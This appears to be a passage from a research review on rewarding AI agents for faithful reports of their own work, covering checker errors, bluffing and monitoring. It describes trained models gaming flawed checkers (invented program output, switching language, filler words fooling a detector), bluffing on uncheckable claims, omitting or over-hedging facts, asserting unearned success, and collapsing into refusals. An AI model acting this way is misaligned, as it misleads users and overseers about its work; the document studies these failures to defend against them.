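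| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer that contains a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
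| Passes any answer that contains a word typical of programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors at a rate of 50% lowered scores by 1.5 to 13.5 points. With a false pass tied to one word, Qwen scored 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in the clean run, and ended well below its starting point. The untrained models rarely triggered that error, so an audit before training would have found a very low false-pass rate and a J close to 1.

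The model stopped doing the sum and began to write program-like text followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. With the polite opening word, it mostly did the arithmetic correctly after the greeting. Accuracy stalled because nearly every answer then earned the reward, so the reward no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

### Which errors a policy learns

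Egashira and colleagues explain the two outcomes with a quantity they call the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They take all the answers that contain the trigger, compute how far a perfect checker would score each one above or below its group, and average the results. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained one model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with the checker passing any answer that contained the phrase. Four of their examples show the pattern:

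| Share of answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase associated with bad answers ruined the model, but a rarer one with the same association disappeared before it could do harm.

Unsupported claims of success in agents' reports resemble the first row. They are already common, since 37% of the reports that Yang and colleagues annotated contained at least one unsupported claim, and a perfect checker would score reports with such claims lower than the others. A matcher that always accepted one common kind of unsupported claim would therefore reward a habit that the policy already has and that is associated with worse reports. This prediction is based on arithmetic problems, which differ from reports in many ways.

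The effect also depends on how often the error occurs. When the programming word produced a false pass only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error and learned almost as fast as in the clean run, probably because a wrong answer with the word was rewarded only half the time, while a model that could do the sums was rewarded more often. At 80%, using the word was rewarded nearly as often as Qwen answered correctly after clean training (85.6%).

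The average false-pass rate was misleading in another test too. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance range of the checker that passed near misses, so that it accepted errors only above the true answer or only below it. The new checker passed fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse models, probably because it pushed them steadily in one direction.

The same checker error can also be harmless when training one policy and ruin the training of another. A model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote the programming word, so its training proceeded as if the checker did not have the error. An audit of a checker on reports from another model, or from an earlier version of the policy, can therefore miss the errors that matter.

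An agent learns to avoid whatever triggers a checker's false alarms. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and went on learning arithmetic, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. After FaithDetector's false alarm about the npm lock file, a report-writing agent could learn to list the directory to show that the file exists, or it could learn the worse response of no longer mentioning the file.

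These errors were artificial, but checkers in actual use make errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's answers became the same generic opening phrase because the judge accepted it. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and settled there within about 170 steps. The damage isn't always so severe. In one study, training on unit tests that passed some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on unseen problems almost unchanged.

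### Omission, vagueness and confidence in reports

If the reward is the share of claims that FaithDetector marks as supported, its error rates give a report with four true claims and one false one an expected reward of 0.81. The reward rises to 0.98 whether the policy deletes the false claim or replaces it with a true one, such as "one of my commands changed the config". This reward therefore doesn't encourage the policy to tell the user about the config rather than omit it. A reward that requires every claim to pass slightly favours omission, because a report with four true claims would earn it 91% of the time and a report with five 89%.

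Vague claims are similarly less likely to fail. "I updated the login code" takes much less evidence from the records to support than "I edited auth.py and session.py, and all tests pass". The effect of making claims that no record can settle depends on how the pipeline scores them, as the calculations below show. Since judges can mistake confident language for success, a policy might also learn to sound confident.

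Researchers have observed something like the last of these in training. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from a judge went up, but its predictions were no more accurate. They also cite an assistant that began to append evaluations of its own answers, calling them helpful or perfect. Confidence alone doesn't always work, though, and in tests against one GPT-4 model, fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Neither of the two trained models was writing reports about its own work, so for reports the effect remains a prediction.

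Agents leave things out of their reports even without training on claim checks, so measuring how that training affects omission requires a baseline. The reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned about one action in eleven. When they gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the session. The agents came from commercial developers whose training rewards are mostly unpublished, so the figures describe agents with no known training on claim checks.

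Most of that omission is harmless, since nobody wants a sentence for every file the agent opened. The measure is also too coarse to show whether a policy is hiding something. It matches each claim to at most one action, so in a session with the median 59 actions and four claims, it counts at least 93% of the actions as unmentioned. Dropping the one claim that mattered would raise that minimum only to 95%. A more useful baseline comes from the file-review experiments by Smyth and colleagues, where 28% of the closing messages from runs with a skipped file did not mention the gap.

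### What factuality rewards did to the length of answers

The closest training evidence comes from chatbot answers about people and general knowledge, which were scored in much the same way, by extracting claims and checking each one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that when they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Under that reward, one correct fact scores as well as fifty and is much easier to produce.

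Rewarding the number of facts as well created a different problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many true facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms. With *F* for the supported claims in an answer and *T* for all its claims,

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

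An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is the share of supported claims with 1 added to the denominator, so each additional true claim raises the score. For the five-claim report above, leaving the false claim in gives 4/6 = 0.67, deleting it gives 4/5 = 0.80 and correcting it gives 5/6 = 0.83, so correcting scores slightly higher than deleting. On six test sets, the model's share of supported claims rose by an average of 23.1 points, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, also describes the detail and relevance terms as a guard against overly short answers.

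In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an independent team (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained five published methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and got much weaker results. The table shows the results on 490 requests for biographies.

| Method | What it rewards | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
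| FLAME | Share of supported claims | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | A balance of that share and the number of supported claims | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for declining | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO (the method of Chen and colleagues) | The three terms above | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, adjusted for what the model seems to know | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

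FAITH had the highest share of supported claims because its answers were about one word long. KnowRL's reward, built for short questions, produced longer and less accurate answers. Several KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals when the researchers used the published learning rate or skipped the method's first training stage. FLAME, whose reward is closest to the share of supported claims in a report, wrote 15% fewer claims and was no more accurate.

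These results don't prove that the reward shortened the answers. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, with less training than in the original papers, and found that reinforcement or preference training changed little after the supervised training. FAITH's supervised examples were themselves short answers. The run that reproduced Chen and colleagues' method in its original setting used a tenth of the published training, so it can't refute their result. With that much training, the detail term did not prevent supported claims per biography from falling from 12.1 to 10.9.

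The evidence on padding is also mixed. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, and 36% of the biographies FactGRPO produced contained at least one such claim. But the figure ranged from 36% to 46% among the methods that gave long answers, so this comparison doesn't establish that training increased padding.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same shortcut, in which the model avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. Adding a reward for the number of claims relative to a baseline answer restored the length but led to the lowest accuracy on three benchmarks. When a reward came from a judge that compared how informative the answers were, the number of claims barely changed.

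Answers became shorter in several studies, went off topic in one, and became uninformative in another. None of the studies measured whether individual claims became vaguer, which may be more harmful in a report.

### When a claim that nobody can check earns a reward

The matcher has nothing to compare some claims with. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what a policy learns if it is rewarded for such claims anyway. In the paper's opening example, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm the answer, because tests can't rule out faults.

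The reward pays *r* for a counterexample that works, nothing for one that fails, and *b* for the answer "correct". On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the share of the model's counterexamples that work. The attempt therefore pays better on average if

*pr* / *b* > 1

GRPO turns this difference in reward into a change in behaviour. For example, a group might contain eight answers to one buggy function, two of them bluffs, with *p* = 0.7, *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.8. The ratio is 0.875. The expected group mean is 0.725, so on average each bluff scores 0.075 above it and each honest attempt 0.025 below it. Training on any group that contains both bluffs and honest attempts therefore makes bluffing more common.

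This comparison ignores the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training the model to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy functions. With this included, a training step makes the model more honest only if

*p̃r* / *b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × (*W*correct × *c*) / (*W*buggy × *b*)

This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. Each *W* measures how uncertain the model still is on functions of that type. It is the sum of *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability that the model answers "buggy", so it shrinks to zero as the model settles on one answer for each function. *c* is how much more reward the right answer earns than the wrong one on correct functions, and *s* is how strongly training on correct functions shifts the answers on buggy ones, relative to training on buggy functions themselves. *p̃* is the success rate with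 more weight on the functions where the model is uncertain.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple condition on models of about 1.5 to 4 billion parameters in three settings: code, logic puzzles in which the model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed from given rules, and school mathematics in which it could answer "I don't know". They called a run collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items, and surviving if it did so on at least 60%.

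| Setting | *p* before training | *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed | *pr*/*b* at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, including those in two further conditions. Each entry in the last two columns is based on one to four runs, and the range for code is wide. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. The correction explains this, because 1 + κ started at about 2.1 on code and fell only as the models settled on the correct functions.

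Runs whose ratio started slightly below 1 could survive because *p* is not fixed. A real checker rewards only attempts that work, so the attempts improve. In one set of runs, *p* rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before bluffs had replaced the attempts. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov trained other models on a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward as the checker gave at the start. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two were undecided.

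Rewarding the honest answer too heavily caused the reverse problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74% before training.

### Uncheckable claims in an agent's report

In a report, the pipeline's rule for unresolved claims corresponds to *b*. The table shows this for a reward equal to the share of supported claims, where a checkable claim earns at most 1 and passes with probability *p*.

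| Treatment of unresolved claims | What such a claim earns | When a checkable claim earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as supported | 1 | Never (at *p* = 1 the two earn the same) |
| Left out of the share | The same as the average of the report's other claims | When *p* is above that average |
| Given half credit | 0.5 | When *p* is above 0.5 |
| Counted as unsupported | 0 | Always |

The second row may surprise developers who think leaving out unresolved claims is neutral. When a claim is left out, the score depends only on the other claims. If those pass 98% of the time, a checkable claim improves the score only if it passes more than 98% of the time. A policy that wrote "the fix should hold up in production" instead of running a test and reporting the result would therefore rarely get a lower score.

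The last row also has a drawback, because some uncheckable statements are true and useful, such as "the layout looked right when I viewed it". They correspond to the correct functions in the code experiment. If the pipeline rewards them, the policy may learn to make similar statements when they are false, but if it never does, the policy may learn to leave out the true ones.

A penalty for false claims can also encourage hedging. In the mathematics setting, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −λ and "I don't know" scored 0, so declining had the higher expected score when λ exceeded *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. FaithDetector passes about 80% of the claims in Yang and colleagues' sample. At that rate, making a typical claim raises the expected score only if the penalty for a flag is less than about four times the reward for a pass. For a claim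 with even odds, the penalty must be smaller than the reward. A heavy penalty could lead the agent to hedge on claims with even odds, which is honest, but also on which files it edited, which is useless to the reader.

No one has tested these predictions on reports, and the comparison is inexact. The models in the experiments had to choose one of two verdicts on each item, whereas an agent can also say nothing. Each verdict also earned its own reward, whereas a report earns one score for all its claims, which makes the signal for each claim less clear. The experiments used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The standard version does, and it would move the threshold, lowering it to *r* = *b* on one of the logic models.

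### Monitoring during training

The first thing to monitor is the checker's error rates on the policy's own reports. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers whose false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. They note that nobody has directly measured how often a policy in training produces exploitable false passes compared with what an earlier audit found.

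The recommended measurements of the checker's error rate, at the start and end of training, are a minimum. In the arithmetic experiment, the checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500, so a developer who waited until the end to measure again would have wasted most of the run. Frequent measurements can use small samples if they only need to detect a large change. For example, about 3% of the claims that FaithDetector passes are unsupported, so a random sample of 50 passed claims would normally include one or two unsupported ones. If the policy learned to get false claims through and that share rose to 30%, the sample would include about 15.

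*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) locates a test suite's false passes task by task before training, then compares them with those exploited during training. A developer checking reports could prepare in a similar way, by listing the kinds of unsupported claim that the matcher tends to accept and tracking how often each appears.

The developer should track claim counts alongside the reward, since a rising share of supported claims means little if the reports are shrinking. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and refusal rates with every factuality score. The shares of unresolved and hedged claims are also worth recording. Individual counts are noisy, so the developer should compare averages over many reports. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two runs of the same extractor returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

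Measuring omissions requires a list that doesn't depend on the report. A program or a person could go through the records and write down what the user needs to know, such as failed commands, skipped files and changes nobody asked for, and then count how many of these the report mentions.

The third safeguard is to have people score a sample from start to finish without seeing the pipeline's verdicts, and never to use their scores in the reward. If the reward rises and the human score doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic checker whose reward began to diverge from true performance at about step 250, and a trained judge whose reward began to diverge near step 450. Chen and colleagues used a faster version of their checker in training and the original for evaluation. This gives some protection, but the two versions share a design and probably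 many errors.

Amatya and colleagues had two people independently label 300 claims. On the claims where the two agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A policy trained on those verdicts would lose reward for many true claims, and a developer who looked only at accepted claims would not see these errors.

### Three reports on the same work

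Yang and colleagues propose a test of the reward. The evaluator keeps the records fixed and scores three reports on them, one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. All three should get the same credit for the task, because the work is the same, but different scores for reporting. The test includes an over-hedged report because a reward for avoiding false claims favours omission. In one case, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. A faithful correction would keep the claim for the other six and name the one it missed. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer be told about the six that were done.

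The login example can serve as a trial, with the original report as the overstated one. A faithful report might read: "I edited auth.py and session.py. The auth tests pass, but I did not run the others. One of my commands changed the config. I have not reproduced the bug." An over-hedged one might read: "I made some changes to the login code. They may help, but please check everything." The last column counts five facts the user needs: the two edits, the limited testing, the config change and the unconfirmed fix.

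| Report | Supported claims | Share supported | *F* / (*T* + 1) | Needed facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 2 of 5 |
| Faithful | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 5 of 5 |
| Over-hedged | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 of 5 |

Even with perfect verdicts, the share of supported claims doesn't distinguish the faithful report from the over-hedged one. Chen and colleagues' altered share ranks all three reports sensibly, but a policy could defeat it by padding. If the overstated report also listed 22 true but trivial facts, such as the names of files the agent had read, it would reach 0.86 as well. A typical session contains 59 actions, so there would usually be enough such facts to list. Counting needed facts stops this kind of padding from raising the score, but someone has to list those facts, and a language model that does so will make its own errors. Yang and colleagues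 have proposed this comparison but not run it.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy with experimental support is to use a trusted checker on some training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker once every ten steps, it largely repaired the runs that had plateaued. For the programming word, this only slightly delayed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent it. In most cases the models kept triggering the error but learned to combine the trigger with correct working. An agent trained this way might keep its confident closing lines but make accurate claims.

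Human annotators could not serve as the trusted checker at scale. A run of the same size would produce 128,000 reports. With four claims per report, annotators would have to check about 51,000 claims if they checked every tenth step, or 256,000 if they checked every second step. The trusted checker would have to be a stronger and more expensive model, which may also have exploitable errors.

The result for the error that fired half the time suggests choosing at random between two matchers for each report, so that a trigger that fools only one of them works half as often. Nobody seems to have tried this on reports. It would help only if the matchers make different mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together gave about as much information as two independent ones would.

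Bottman and Oblomkov found that the order of training matters. They first trained a model with a high reward for honest attempts that the checker accepted, then cut the reward to a level at which the untrained model would have moved towards bluffing. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way ended up 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained at the lower reward from the start. For reports, a developer might start with high rewards for claims backed by a clear record and reward uncheckable claims only later. The method depends on the agent getting better at producing evidence in the first phase.

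Yang and colleagues warn that training directly against a detector such as FaithDetector may also teach agents to evade it. They leave open whether claim-level feedback would make reports more faithful without slowing progress on the tasks.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. A policy that reports what it believes and a policy that reports what the evaluator would accept earn the same reward wherever the evaluator can tell what is true. They differ on matters the evaluator can't observe, so the reward can't be used to determine which of the two the training has produced. The theorem doesn't imply that the dishonest policy is the likely result.

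It also leaves open methods that examine the model's internal state. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the activations of one logic model before reinforcement learning, to predict which conclusions followed from the rules. When they applied it to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, it still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models seem to have kept a distinction that was no longer reflected in their answers. But the scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff the classifier gave the same wrong verdict as the model on 55% to 98% of the puzzles in question. Resetting the cutoff would require examples with known answers.
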